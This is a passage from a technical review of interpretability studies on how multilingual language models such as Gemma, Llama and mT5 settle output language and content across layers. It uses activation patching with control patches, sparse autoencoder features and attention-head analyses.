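With single words, the answer shows what a patch transferred, because "limone" and "书" each belong to one combination of concept and language. Results with whole sentences are harder to interpret. Suppose a model translates a sentence badly from Kashmiri into Chinese but well from Hindi into English. If patching a latent from the Hindi–English run into the Kashmiri run makes the model produce a good English translation, the latent may have supplied the meaning of the sentence. But it may have supplied only a general instruction to answer in English, while the model took the meaning from the Kashmiri text.

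To find out which, Qian and Scherrer compared such patches with control patches that could not contain the sentence's meaning (*Language Defaults Before Content*).

### The same sentence, translated well and badly

Qian and Scherrer took their sentences mainly from FLORES+, a collection with translations into many languages. They looked for sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, as rated by xCOMET-XL, a model trained to judge translations. The source prompt uses the good direction and the target prompt uses the bad one, so both prompts have the same content. For example, the translations of 550 sentences scored at least 0.9 from Hindi into English but less than 0.5 from Kashmiri into English.

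The 22 translation contrasts fall into three groups:

| Languages | Contrasts | Example of a target prompt | Example of a source prompt | What a patch can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same output language | 7 | Kashmiri → English | Hindi → English | content |
| Same input language | 9 | English → Nynorsk | English → Swedish | output language |
| No shared direction | 6 | Kashmiri → Chinese | Hindi → English | both |

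Nynorsk is one of the two written standards of Norwegian. Nine more contrasts use Belebele, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension whose passages also come from FLORES. In each contrast, the model answers a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. It answers with a letter from A to D, so the output language plays no role.

Each patch replaces or shifts one layer's output latent at the last token of the target prompt. It applies only while the model predicts the first token of its answer. The model then writes the rest of the translation without further patching, so any lasting change must come from the new first token or from later tokens attending to the patched position.

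### Four patches

Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be the last-token latents for sentence *i* in the source and target runs, both taken after the same layer. A bar over a symbol denotes the average over all *N* sentences in a contrast.

| Patch | New latent in the target run |
|---|---|
| Matched | $s_i$ |
| Shuffled | $s_k$, from a different sentence *k* |
| Rescaled mean | $\gamma\,\bar{s}$ |
| Mean difference | $t_i + (\bar{s} - \bar{t})$ |

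Averaging shortens a vector, so the factor

$$\gamma = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \lVert s_k \rVert}{\lVert \bar{s} \rVert}$$

restores the usual length. The rescaled mean does almost the opposite of the mean patch that Dumas and colleagues used. It averages many sentences from one language pair, which preserves what prompts for that pair have in common, such as the output language.

It helps to split each latent into the average for its direction and a remainder specific to the sentence: $s_i = \bar{s} + c_i$ and $t_i = \bar{t} + c'_i$. Apart from the rescaling, the four patches then insert

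$$\bar{s} + c_i, \qquad \bar{s} + c_k, \qquad \bar{s}, \qquad \bar{s} + c'_i.$$

All four contain $\bar{s}$ and differ only in the part specific to a sentence. Several patterns of results are possible:

- If all four patches have the same effect, the effect comes from $\bar{s}$ and needs nothing from this sentence. The success of the mean difference also shows that adding one fixed vector is enough.
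- If the matched patch works better than the shuffled one, later layers use information about this sentence.
- If the shuffled patch makes the output worse than no patch at all, the wrong content misleads the later layers.
- If the shuffled patch works but the rescaled mean fails, the latents carry general information in a form that averaging destroys.

In late layers, information specific to a sentence may be little more than the first word that the source run is about to output, so it is not necessarily the sentence's meaning.

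### Measuring a translation with chrF++

Most of the results are in chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a translation and a reference translation. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, computes it from sequences of up to six characters and up to two words. If *P* is the average share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and *R* the average share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation, the score is

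$$100 \cdot \frac{5PR}{4P + R}.$$

This formula gives *R* twice the weight of *P*. The score compares wording, so a good paraphrase loses points. Even a poor English sentence shares many short letter sequences with an English reference, so a change of language can raise the score considerably without any new content. This makes the controls essential.

### English first, content one layer later

In six contrasts, the source prompt asks for English and the target prompt for another language. Together they contain 980 sentences. The table shows how much each patch raised the chrF++ score against the English reference, compared with the unpatched output:

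| Patch | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Rescaled mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, every patch gained less than 2 points. At layer 16 all four worked, and the difference between the matched and shuffled patches was −0.02. A latent from an unrelated sentence worked as well as one from the matching sentence, so the patch at this layer supplied the language, while the content came from the model's own prompt. Between 68 and 94 percent of the translations switched to English, depending on the contrast.

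More than half of the 980 sentences come from one contrast, Kashmiri into Chinese against Hindi into English, so the pooled gains mostly reflect that case. But the median onset layer was between 15 and 17 in all six contrasts and with every type of patch.

The seven contrasts with a shared output language show at which layer content begins to matter, because the patch cannot change the language. At layer 17, the matched patch raised the score by 1.79 points, while the shuffled patch lowered it by 2.35. Comparing the patches sentence by sentence, Qian and Scherrer report a gap of 4.43 points, up from 0.43 at layer 16. In the English contrasts, the gap opened at the same layer, where the matched patch raised the score by 36.1 and the shuffled patch by 31.8.

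The effect was much larger for reading comprehension. With the matched patch, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. The shuffled patch levelled off at 0.26 and the rescaled mean at 0.24, about the accuracy of guessing among four letters.

Unpatched accuracy was only 0.10 because the contrasts consist of questions that the model had answered incorrectly. Replacing a wrong letter with an arbitrary one therefore raises accuracy. Without the shuffled patch as a control, a rise from 0.10 to 0.26 could be mistaken for a partial transfer of content.

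With the matched patch at layer 17, the model repeated the source run's choice, right or wrong, in 80 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent one layer earlier. The patch may therefore transfer the chosen letter and not an understanding of the passage. The translation results point to the same layer and don't depend on a choice among four letters.

### Later layers and other models

When the source prompt asked for a language other than English, the switch usually came at layers 22 to 24 and affected fewer translations. At the most effective layer, 44 percent of outputs changed from Khmer to Chinese and 42 percent from Khmer to Hindi, but only 12 percent from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8 percent from Ukrainian to Russian.

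The onset layer is the median over the translations that switched. For the two pairs of related languages, only about 18 and 12 translations switched, so the estimate of layer 24 is less certain than the estimate for English.

The low rates may also simply reflect that Nynorsk and Swedish share a first word. A patch at a late layer mainly determines the first token. Replacing a Chinese first word with an English one makes the model much more likely to continue in English, but "Det" can begin a sentence in either Nynorsk or Swedish. A patch could copy "Det" correctly from the Swedish run, and the model could still continue in Nynorsk.

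Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the English switch | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the content onset | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |

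The last two rows are differences in chrF++. In Qwen, the difference at the English switch was not statistically significant. In Llama, it was significant but made up only 1.6 percent of the patch's total effect at that layer. Llama's switch to English was also gradual, taking place over layers 10 to 13. The overlap makes the exact one-layer gap less meaningful in Llama, but sentence-specific information still became important after the language signal did.

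### Is English a default or just the requested language?

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as an English default, which the model replaces with the required language in later layers. But every source prompt in the six contrasts explicitly asked for English, so its latent could carry that request, just as the latents of Dumas and colleagues carried a request for Italian. Evidence for a default has to come from runs with prompts that request another language.

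The mean-difference patch strengthens this objection. It adds $\bar{s} - \bar{t}$, so anything the two directions have in common cancels out. An English bias that was equally strong in all runs at layer 16 could therefore not cause the switch. The added vector must contain something that distinguishes prompts for English output from prompts for Chinese, Russian or Nynorsk output.

English could still be a default in a weaker sense. The added vector might mainly remove the signal for Chinese, and the model would then fall back on English. Removing the Chinese signal without adding one for English would test this.

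Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, did something close to this in Gemma 3 12B. They zeroed the outputs of the 1 percent of attention heads most important for the output language. Translations into English stayed in English, which they call a "strong default behavior". But when the model translated from English into other languages, it mixed several languages within one sentence rather than simply switching to English.

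Models' ordinary behaviour also provides evidence of a default language. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examines models that answer questions using retrieved documents. When these models answered in the wrong language, it was usually English, even when neither the requested language nor the documents' language was English. This shows that models tend to fall back on English when they fail, but not that every successful run passes through an English stage.

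The late switches to other languages at first seem to support such a stage. If the output language were set as early for Russian or Hindi as it is for English, a patch at layer 16 should transfer those languages too, but it mostly didn't.

As an exception, the output switched early, at layer 17, when the target prompt asked for Kashmiri and the source prompt asked for Russian or Ukrainian. The switch measure counts scripts here, so it can't separate Russian from Ukrainian, but the source latents must already have contained something that favours Cyrillic. Qian and Scherrer attribute the early switch to the model's weak command of Kashmiri, which almost any other language can override. If so, a late switch between two languages the model knows better doesn't show that the source latent lacked the requested language earlier, because the target run may have restored its own language.

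The German result has a similar problem. A patch from a Russian-to-German prompt also changed the output of a Kashmiri-to-Chinese run at an early layer, so Qian and Scherrer extend the default to well-resourced languages in Latin script. But the onset measure for this contrast compares counts of Latin letters and Chinese characters, so an English output would also count as a switch. A separate measure gives the share of outputs in German, taken at its highest layer. If patches at layer 16 already produced German, they transferred the requested language, but if they produced English, that would be strong evidence for a default, because neither prompt asked for English.

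Qian and Scherrer also applied the logit lens to a run that translated English into Nynorsk. The probability of English function words, such as "the", rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. This is more direct evidence of an English stage, since the prompt asked for Nynorsk. But English was the input language, and the peak came six layers after the patches had their effect. Bayazit and colleagues also found that the logit lens tends to favour English.

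Later layers also don't always override an early English signal. After a patch at layer 16, most translations stayed in English, even though the target prompt still asked for Chinese and the remaining layers could have restored it. The patching results are consistent with a competition between requested languages, in which English wins early against most others and Russian wins early only against a weak one. In that case, English would have an advantage without being the starting point of every translation. Patching from a prompt that requests no language would better test whether English is that starting point.

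### Looking for the language signal in sparse features

The success of the mean difference shows that one direction can switch the output to English. Qian and Scherrer next asked whether this direction consists of a few identifiable features. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a latent *h* from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_f a_f(h)\,d_f$$

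Each $d_f$ is a feature's direction, $a_f(h) \geq 0$ is its strength in this latent, and *b* is a constant vector. Most strengths are zero. The autoencoders for Gemma had about 262,000 features, of which roughly 100 to 150 were active in any one latent. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable property, such as text in French.

Qian and Scherrer tested how well features describe the English direction $\bar{s} - \bar{t}$ by combining the 50 most relevant features and measuring how much of the direction's squared length they could reproduce. The share was 80 percent at layer 13, 48 percent at layer 15, 54 percent at layer 16, and 76 percent at layer 17. The features described the direction worst at layers 15 and 16, where it began to control the output.

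They then tried to change the language with features alone, by removing features of the target prompt's direction, adding features of the source prompt's direction, or doing both. After manual checks, they had three to seven features per layer. English remained at 0 to 5 percent of outputs, the same as without a patch, while the matched, rescaled-mean and mean-difference patches produced English in 76 to 97 percent. Using up to 100 features, a smaller dictionary and four times the strength didn't help either.

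The features may still contribute to the switch. They reproduce 54 percent of the English direction at layer 16, while fifty random directions would reproduce only about 2 percent of a vector in Gemma's 2,560-dimensional residual stream. Patching the part of the English direction that the features reproduce, and separately the part they miss, would show which part changes the language.

In another experiment, Qian and Scherrer took the matched latent and subtracted every feature that was active in fewer than 90 percent of a contrast's sentences. At layer 16, this reduced latent still switched the language and scored 4.60 points higher than the full one. The English signal must therefore be in the features that most sentences share, in the part of the latent that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, or in both. From layer 17 onward, the same subtraction lowered the score, by 3.58 points at layer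 17 and by 18.48 at layer 28. Removing an equal amount from randomly chosen features gave worse results at every layer. These results support the earlier finding that sentence-specific information becomes important at layer 17.

Related languages gave the opposite result. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features reproduced 91 to 95 percent of the direction between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian. But adding or removing features hardly changed the output language, and even the full matched patch switched only 6 to 7 percent of outputs, against 0 to 3 percent without a patch. So features can closely reproduce the difference between two languages at a position where changing it has little effect on the output.

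The failure to produce English may partly reflect a shortage of features specific to English. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for features that are active in every sentence of a language but not in random sequences of tokens. They usually found fewer than five per language. Removing a language's top two features made the model worse at predicting text in that language but not in others, except for English, where removing them changed almost nothing. They suggest that English is spread over many features because the model entangles it with general concepts.

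Switching away from English seems to be easier. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed one feature in one layer of Gemma 2 9B while the model continued English prompts. With the best feature and layer for each target language, the output was in that language 97.8 percent of the time for Chinese, 93.8 percent for Japanese, 88.8 percent for Spanish and 85.2 percent for French. The most effective layers were in the middle and later parts of the model.

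According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), autoencoders trained only on English text represent the features of other languages weakly or lose them altogether. A search for these features can therefore fail even if the model has them.

Reconstruction error is a further limit. The difference between a latent and its reconstruction was 4 to 10 percent as long as the latent for Gemma, 27 to 55 percent for Qwen, and 45 to 74 percent for Llama. Qian and Scherrer again failed to switch Qwen to English with features, and they did not run the test on Llama because they considered its reconstructions too poor. Even Gemma's smaller error could matter if the difference between two languages makes up only a small part of the latent.

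Finally, each of their patches changed only one token position. In Llama, they found no feature exclusive to one language at the last token, but Wong and colleagues found such features in the same model by averaging over all tokens of ordinary sentences. The choice between Nynorsk and Swedish may also depend on tokens that a last-token patch doesn't change, such as the name of the language or the solved examples.

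## Whether language or content is settled first

In both word and sentence translation, a language signal took effect at the last token earlier than the content did. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2025) found that when models complete facts, the last token first encodes what the prompt asks about and only then the language of the answer. Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the order they found. Most, but not all, of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "content".

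### Patching facts from English into other languages

Each fact has a subject (Greece), a relation (capital of) and an object (Athens). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. Fierro and colleagues took facts in English and ten other languages from mParaRel, a collection of Wikidata facts with sentence templates in 45 languages. They kept only facts that the model completed correctly.

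They tested three models. XGLM, with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers, and EuroLLM-9B are decoder-only, like all the models discussed so far. The third, mT5-xl, is an encoder-decoder. Its encoder reads the prompt, and a separate 24-layer decoder writes the answer.

Blocking attention from the last token to the subject did the most damage in later layers of all three models, so the subject's information arrives late. This method couldn't show when the relation or the language arrives, so they patched the last token in three kinds of prompt pair (the examples are illustrations):

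| Source prompt | Target prompt | Mixed answer | What the latent then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Greece is" | "The official language of England is" | "London" | the relation, but not the object |
| "The capital of Greece is" | "La capital de Inglaterra es" | "London" | the language, but not the object |
| "The capital of Greece is" | "El idioma oficial de Grecia es" | "Atenas" | the relation, but not the language |

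In XGLM, the relation transferred from layer 13 and the object by layer 22. Between layers 15 and 21, patches of the third kind mainly transferred the relation without the language. The language transferred near the start of the layers where the model extracts the object, roughly 18 to 28. These ranges overlap because they come from different prompt pairs and several languages. In EuroLLM, the order was also relation, language, then object.

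The next table shows the share of prompt pairs that produced the two cross-language mixed answers. It covers the six languages in which all three models answered enough factual prompts correctly. A pair presumably counts if the answer appeared at any patched layer.

| Target language | XGLM "London" | XGLM "Atenas" | EuroLLM "London" | EuroLLM "Atenas" | mT5 "London" | mT5 "Atenas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
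| Spanish | 26.0% | 18.0% | 34.2% | 41.7% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| Vietnamese | 34.4% | 9.1% | 16.1% | 3.9% | 20.2% | 1.0% |
| Turkish | 16.4% | 36.4% | 25.4% | 56.9% | 26.2% | 2.9% |
| Russian | 51.4% | 64.8% | 63.5% | 61.7% | 36.1% | 6.3% |
| Ukrainian | 21.3% | 17.1% | 62.5% | 66.0% | 31.8% | 3.7% |
| Arabic | 39.5% | 40.1% | 65.7% | 52.8% | 31.9% | 1.9% |

Answers that would indicate a different order were mostly rare. If the object arrived before the language, patches of the second kind should give "Atenas", but such answers never exceeded 8.7 percent for any model and language. If the language arrived before the relation, patches of the third kind should give "Greek". In EuroLLM, this happened in fewer than 10 percent of pairs for each language in the table.

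The order is not equally clear in every language. For Vietnamese, which was not in EuroLLM's training data, the equivalent of "Greek" was slightly more common than the equivalent of "Atenas" (8 pairs against 4). For Ukrainian in XGLM, each appeared in 6 of 35 pairs. A large number of pairs can also be misleading. XGLM's Hebrew results cover 962 pairs, but the model completed only 13 Hebrew facts correctly, so the pairs must reuse the same few facts. Fierro and colleagues excluded languages with so few facts from their main analysis.

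The answer "London" is also evidence that the subject is represented independently of language, because the model applied an instruction from an English prompt to a subject it had read as "Inglaterra". Fierro and colleagues conclude that subjects and relations are largely independent of language, while the model extracts the object in a way specific to the output language. However, their cross-language source prompts were always in English, so the result may depend on English having a privileged role. Patching from Turkish into Korean, for example, would be a stronger test of independence.

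### Why the encoder-decoder differs

In mT5's decoder, patching transferred the relation at layers 15 to 21 and the language at about layers 15 to 19. Because the two emerged at nearly the same time, a patch rarely transferred one without the other. The object was in place by layer 18, and the "London" answers show that the language could still be in place before the object.

Fierro and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture. Every decoder layer in mT5 can access the encoder's finished representation of the prompt, so the decoder does not need to retrieve the relation and the language at different stages. In a decoder-only model, the latents at earlier tokens change from layer to layer, and the last token can retrieve each piece of information when it becomes most usable.

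The few mixed answers in mT5 weakly suggest that language is settled first. "Greek" was more common than "Atenas" in all ten languages (7.5 to 25.9 percent versus 0 to 6.3 percent). But because most patches produced neither answer, Fierro and colleagues could not determine whether mT5 entangles relation and language.

### Three meanings of content

The three studies all patch the last token, but they vary different things:

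| | Dumas and colleagues | Fierro and colleagues | Qian and Scherrer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | translating a word | completing a fact | translating a sentence |
| Main models | Llama 2 7B | XGLM 7.5B, EuroLLM-9B, mT5-xl | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Patched token | opening quotation mark | end of the unfinished sentence (in mT5, the decoder's last token) | colon after the language name |
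| Output language | named and shown in examples | implied by the language of the prompt | named and shown in examples |
| "Content" | the concept of the word | the relation, and separately the object | whatever is specific to the sentence |
| Order | language, concept | relation, language, object (decoder-only models) | English signal, content, specific language |

In translation, both prompts share the relation "translate", so a patch can't show when it arrives. The concept BOOK corresponds more closely to the object of a fact, since both depend on the particular item in the prompt. On that basis, Dumas and colleagues and Fierro and colleagues agree that the language arrives before the item-specific answer. The order "relation, language, concept" would fit both sets of results.

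English-only experiments support this reading. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) copied the last token's activations from one short prompt into another in four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the source prompt asked for the language of Japan and the target prompt asked for the capital of France, patches in middle layers tended to produce "French" and patches in late layers tended to produce "Japanese". "French" combines the source's relation with the target's country, just as "limone" combines the source's language with the target's concept. In both tasks, the instruction reaches the last token at an earlier layer than the item it applies to.

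In each model, the relation took effect 10 to 16 layers before the specific answer. Each was counted as taking effect at the first of two consecutive tested layers where more than 40 percent of patches succeeded. To check that the patches didn't just copy an answer, Agarwal also used source prompts about the wrong country. At each model's best layer, 79 to 86 percent of these patches still applied the source's relation to the target's country, and at most 11 percent copied the source's answer.

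The threshold strongly affects where the relation begins. In Llama 3 8B, it began at layer 4 with a 20 percent threshold, layer 10 with 40 percent and layer 14 with 50 percent, while the specific answer still began at layer 18 or 20. Qian and Scherrer found the switch to English at layer 13 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of threshold could therefore determine whether the relation or the English signal comes first in such a model, and the tasks also differed.

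### When an instruction arrives and when the model carries it out

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, propose yet another order for facts. They conclude that the model they studied, Llama 3.2 3B, recalls a fact in English and then translates it, so the object comes before the output language. They applied the logit lens to the model, which has 28 layers. At layer 16, the English word for the relation was the top prediction for 43.3 percent of English prompts and 32.7 percent of prompts in other languages. For Japanese prompts that the model answered correctly, the English answer ranked first on average at layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers.

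This can be compatible with the patching results because the two methods measure different events. A patch can transfer an instruction to answer in Japanese as soon as that instruction reaches the last token, while the logit lens shows Japanese only once the model has begun to turn the answer into a Japanese word. The instruction could therefore reach the last token before the concept does but take effect after it.

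Patching can test this explanation. If the language instruction arrived after the object, some layers would encode the object but not the output language, and patching a latent from an English prompt into a Spanish prompt at those layers would produce "Atenas". Fierro and colleagues rarely saw this result, but they tested other models. Running the same patch in Llama 3.2 3B would show whether the language instruction arrives as late there as the logit lens suggests.

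The last stage that Qian and Scherrer describe is similarly ambiguous. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, the logit lens gave Cyrillic text a probability of only 0.05 to 0.10 up to layer 23, then 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. Most switches to languages other than English also began at layers 22 to 24. Patches at these layers may transfer a first word that is already in the new language, so the layer where a switch begins may not be where the model settles on a language.

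### The conflict that remains

This distinction doesn't explain why earlier patches failed. In Llama 2, Italian took effect about 40 percent of the way through the model, before the concept. In the newer models, the choice between related languages was settled 71 to 88 percent of the way through, well after the content. Either Gemma's last token received the Russian or Chinese instruction late, or Gemma restored the target prompt's language after an early patch, which Llama 2 didn't do.

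Part of the contrast may come from the choice of languages. Italian would belong to the well-resourced Latin-script languages that Qian and Scherrer expect to take effect early, but they didn't test it as a source output language, and Dumas and colleagues didn't patch Chinese into an Italian prompt. A single model could therefore show both the early effect seen for Italian in Llama 2 and the late effect seen for Chinese in Gemma. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which covers seven models from four families, also reports that control over the output language depends on the direction of the switch.

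The model's strength in the language being replaced could matter too. Llama 2's training text contained very little Chinese, so Italian may have displaced it early, as Russian displaced Kashmiri in Gemma. But weakness alone can't explain early replacement, because Gemma is also weak in Khmer, which Chinese and Hindi replaced only in late layers.

The studies also differ in answer length. A single word is largely fixed by its first token, but a model that starts a sentence in Russian can still return to the requested language. An early patch might transfer a language signal strong enough to determine the language of one word but not of a whole sentence. None of the studies varies answer length while keeping the model and languages fixed.

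### What can be said about order

The evidence supports claims about the order in which language and content take effect at one position, in one task and one model, but not about which of them a model as a whole processes first.

Agarwal shows that the effect of a patch depends heavily on the token position. In early layers, patching the item supplied by the prompt, such as a country, transferred that item in 90 to 100 percent of cases, while patching the last token did so in only about 2.4 percent. In late layers, the rates were 2 to 4 percent at the item and 88 to 97 percent at the last token. Information about the item was present from the start, but not yet at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Similarly, in translation, a concept patch at "citron" can start at layer 0.

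Settling the remaining disagreement requires testing single words, facts and sentences in the same model, with the same languages and control patches. English, Italian, Russian and Chinese would give twelve ordered pairs of output languages. For each task and pair, the experiment would patch in matched, shuffled and averaged latents at every layer and report the onset layers at several thresholds.

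Two additions to the experiment would separate the explanations further. The first is to compare fact prompts that imply the output language, as in mParaRel, with fact prompts that name it, as translation prompts do. If naming the language makes it take effect before the relation, the order depends on the prompt. The second is to use word prompts that ask for either a translation or an opposite, so that the relation varies and one can see when it takes effect. If Italian still took effect early and Chinese late in every task, the order would depend mainly on the language. If the order differed only between Llama 2 and the newer models, their training or architecture would be the more likely cause.

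## Patching attention heads, subspaces and features

A latent contains all the information the model has gathered at one position, so replacing the whole latent can't show which part encodes the language and which the concept. In the last-token sweep of Llama 2, for instance, no patch could insert the concept BOOK without also inserting the instruction to answer in Italian. Researchers have since patched smaller parts of the model, namely attention heads, subspaces of the residual stream, and features.

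An experiment can show that attention heads, subspaces or features separate language from concept only if two patches work on the same prompts. One must change the language and keep the concept, and the other must change the concept and keep the language. Success with only one is weaker evidence. For example, if the source and target prompts share a concept, a part that carries both properties will appear to carry only the language.

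### How to patch part of a latent

Leaving aside a normalization step, head *k* in layer *j* adds the following vector at token *i*:

$$o_i^{(j,k)} = W_O \sum_{m \le i} a_{im}\, W_V\, h_m^{(j-1)}$$

The weight $a_{im}$ is the head's attention weight on token *m*, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's own matrices. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 heads in each layer, $W_V$ reduces the 4,096 numbers of a latent to 128, so each head can write only into a 128-dimensional subspace. Patching a head works like patching a whole latent, except that it replaces only $o_i^{(j,k)}$. The latent from the previous layer and the outputs of all other heads still come from the target prompt. Many studies insert a head's average output over a set of source prompts.

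A subspace patch works on the latent itself. If the columns of *U* are *r* perpendicular directions of length one, then $P = UU^\top$ projects any vector onto the subspace they span, and the patch is

$$h(T) := h(T) + P\,\bigl(h(S) - h(T)\bigr).$$

The latent now has the source prompt's values inside the subspace and keeps the target prompt's values everywhere else. Suppose *h*(*T*) is (1, 4, 2), *h*(*S*) is (5, 0, 3), and *P* keeps only the first coordinate. The patched latent is then (5, 4, 2). Patching the complement instead, with *I* − *P* in place of *P*, serves as a control and gives (1, 0, 3).

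Finding the right subspace is the hard part. Even a patch that changes the output as intended can be misleading, because it may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use.

### Heads that copy word meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues searched for heads that copy a whole word's meaning instead of its next token. For example, a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The source prompt contains some random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again, so the model should expect "waxwing" next. The target prompt has an unrelated first half. They patched one head at a time at the last random token, supplied the "w" themselves, and measured whether "ax" became more probable. A head that raises this probability has passed on information about more than the next token. They averaged the effect over 1,024 names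 and called the highest-scoring heads concept induction heads. They also ranked heads for copying a single random token, and called the top heads in that ranking token induction heads.

Concept heads and token heads have different functions. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top concept heads in Llama 2 7B with averages from unrelated text, the model got worse at producing translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Doing the same to the token heads left the model unable to copy nonsense reliably but did not harm its performance on the other tasks. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated word for word.

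For translation, they used the prompts of Dumas and colleagues and patched the concept heads at the last token from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one. If the source word was "child", the model gave the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, or 8 percent of the model's 1,024. Patching the whole latent at the last token could not produce this combination of the source concept and the target prompt's output language. Patching heads can therefore move the concept without the language, even at a position where the latent contains both.

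Patching the function-vector heads instead made the model answer German–Russian prompts in English while keeping the concept, so both halves of the test succeeded for these prompts. But the same kind of patch from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese did not make the model answer in Italian. English may be a special case, because the model could have fallen back on it. The function-vector heads worked best on the language pairs where the concept heads worked worst. The two groups also overlap, since the same head ranks first in both lists in each of the two Llama models.

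Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of the concept heads to transform latents of Llama 2 7B and then tested word analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The nearest latent was correct in 80 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for untransformed latents. The token heads' weights brought out spelling instead, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. This suggests that meaning and surface form lie in partly different directions, but it doesn't show that later layers use those directions separately.

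### Heads for the output language and heads for translating

Lasnier and colleagues extended head patching to whole sentences. They tested 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back. Each source prompt contained five solved translations and no instruction, and the target prompts spoiled these examples in one of two ways:

| Corruption | Answers in the solved examples | What the prompt no longer shows |
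|---|---|---|
| Language | correct translations into a mixture of languages | which language to use |
| Meaning | unrelated sentences in the right language | that the answer should match the input |

For each head, they inserted its average output from the source prompts and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{patched}) - \log p(y \mid \text{corrupted})$$

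A head with a large Δ under the first corruption is called a "language head", and one with a large Δ under the second is called a "translation head". Because a sentence has many tokens, the researchers measured Δ at the token where the predictions with and without the corruption differed most. When they measured at the first token instead, the top heads were mostly the same.

Only 5 to 10 heads stood out under each corruption, fewer than 1 percent of the total, and they were largely the same in all directions. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5 percent of language heads and the top 5 percent of translation heads had a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one) of 0.13. Lasnier and colleagues describe the groups as mostly disjoint, but the overlap is greater than chance. An index of 0.13 means that about 23 percent of each group also belongs to the other,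 whereas random groups of this size would share about 5 percent.

When Gemma 3 12B translated from English, it mixed languages without its language heads, but without its translation heads it repeated the input or translated badly. In another test, the prompt contained only the sentence to translate, with no examples or instruction. Adding the average outputs of about 1 percent of the heads from each group gave translations about as good as those from an explicit instruction, but adding the outputs of only one group did not.

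The translation heads' outputs were largely interchangeable between translation directions. Lasnier and colleagues combined the language vectors for one direction with translation vectors from another, and translation quality barely changed, except with languages the model handles poorly, such as Wolof. The top translation head's average output had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 between directions. The top language head's average outputs were highly similar mainly between directions with the same output language.

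However, the study separates two instructions, "translate" and "use this language", rather than language from concept. An average over many sentences can't carry the meaning of any one of them, so the translation heads cannot have supplied the content. They seem to supply an instruction to preserve the input's meaning, which corresponds to the relation in the factual prompts of Fierro and colleagues. Finding the heads that carry a sentence's content would require patching outputs from a specific sentence, as the concept-head experiment does for single words.

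### Which heads different languages share

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used ordinary text to look for output-language heads in Gaperon, a family of French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The source prompts were passages of 20 to 100 words in French, German, Italian or Spanish, and the target prompts were the English versions. They inserted a head's average output from one of the four languages and measured whether the first token of the continuation in that language became more probable.

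In the 8B model, the lists of the ten most important heads for any two languages had Jaccard indices between 0.33 and 0.67, meaning they shared five to eight heads. Across all three model sizes, the index was never below 0.18, or three shared heads, whereas random lists would be expected to have an index below 0.01. The same heads thus help to set several output languages, presumably by writing a different vector for each. But the passages had the same content in every language, so the experiment can't show whether these heads also carry content.

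Disabling some of these heads made all three models worse at predicting German text, but in the 8B and 24B models it had no significant effect on French. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because they saw so much of it in training. English seems to be Gemma's default. Patching into a model's default language is therefore a poor test of whether a head carries the requested language.

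Heads that carry content may be shared less evenly. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) studied questions that need an intermediate answer. To name the capital of Rod Laver's country, for example, a model first has to identify Australia. In Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, they found a group of heads that passes on the intermediate answer in all five languages they tested, plus additional heads for each language. The language-specific groups overlapped little, with average Jaccard indices of 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. These figures exaggerate the difference between languages, because the researchers removed the common heads before forming the groups. When the models answered a question correctly in English but not in another language, amplifying the common heads corrected up to 51.7 percent of the failures. A concept may therefore reach the last token by both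 a shared route and a language-specific one.

### Choosing French or Spanish with 92 dimensions

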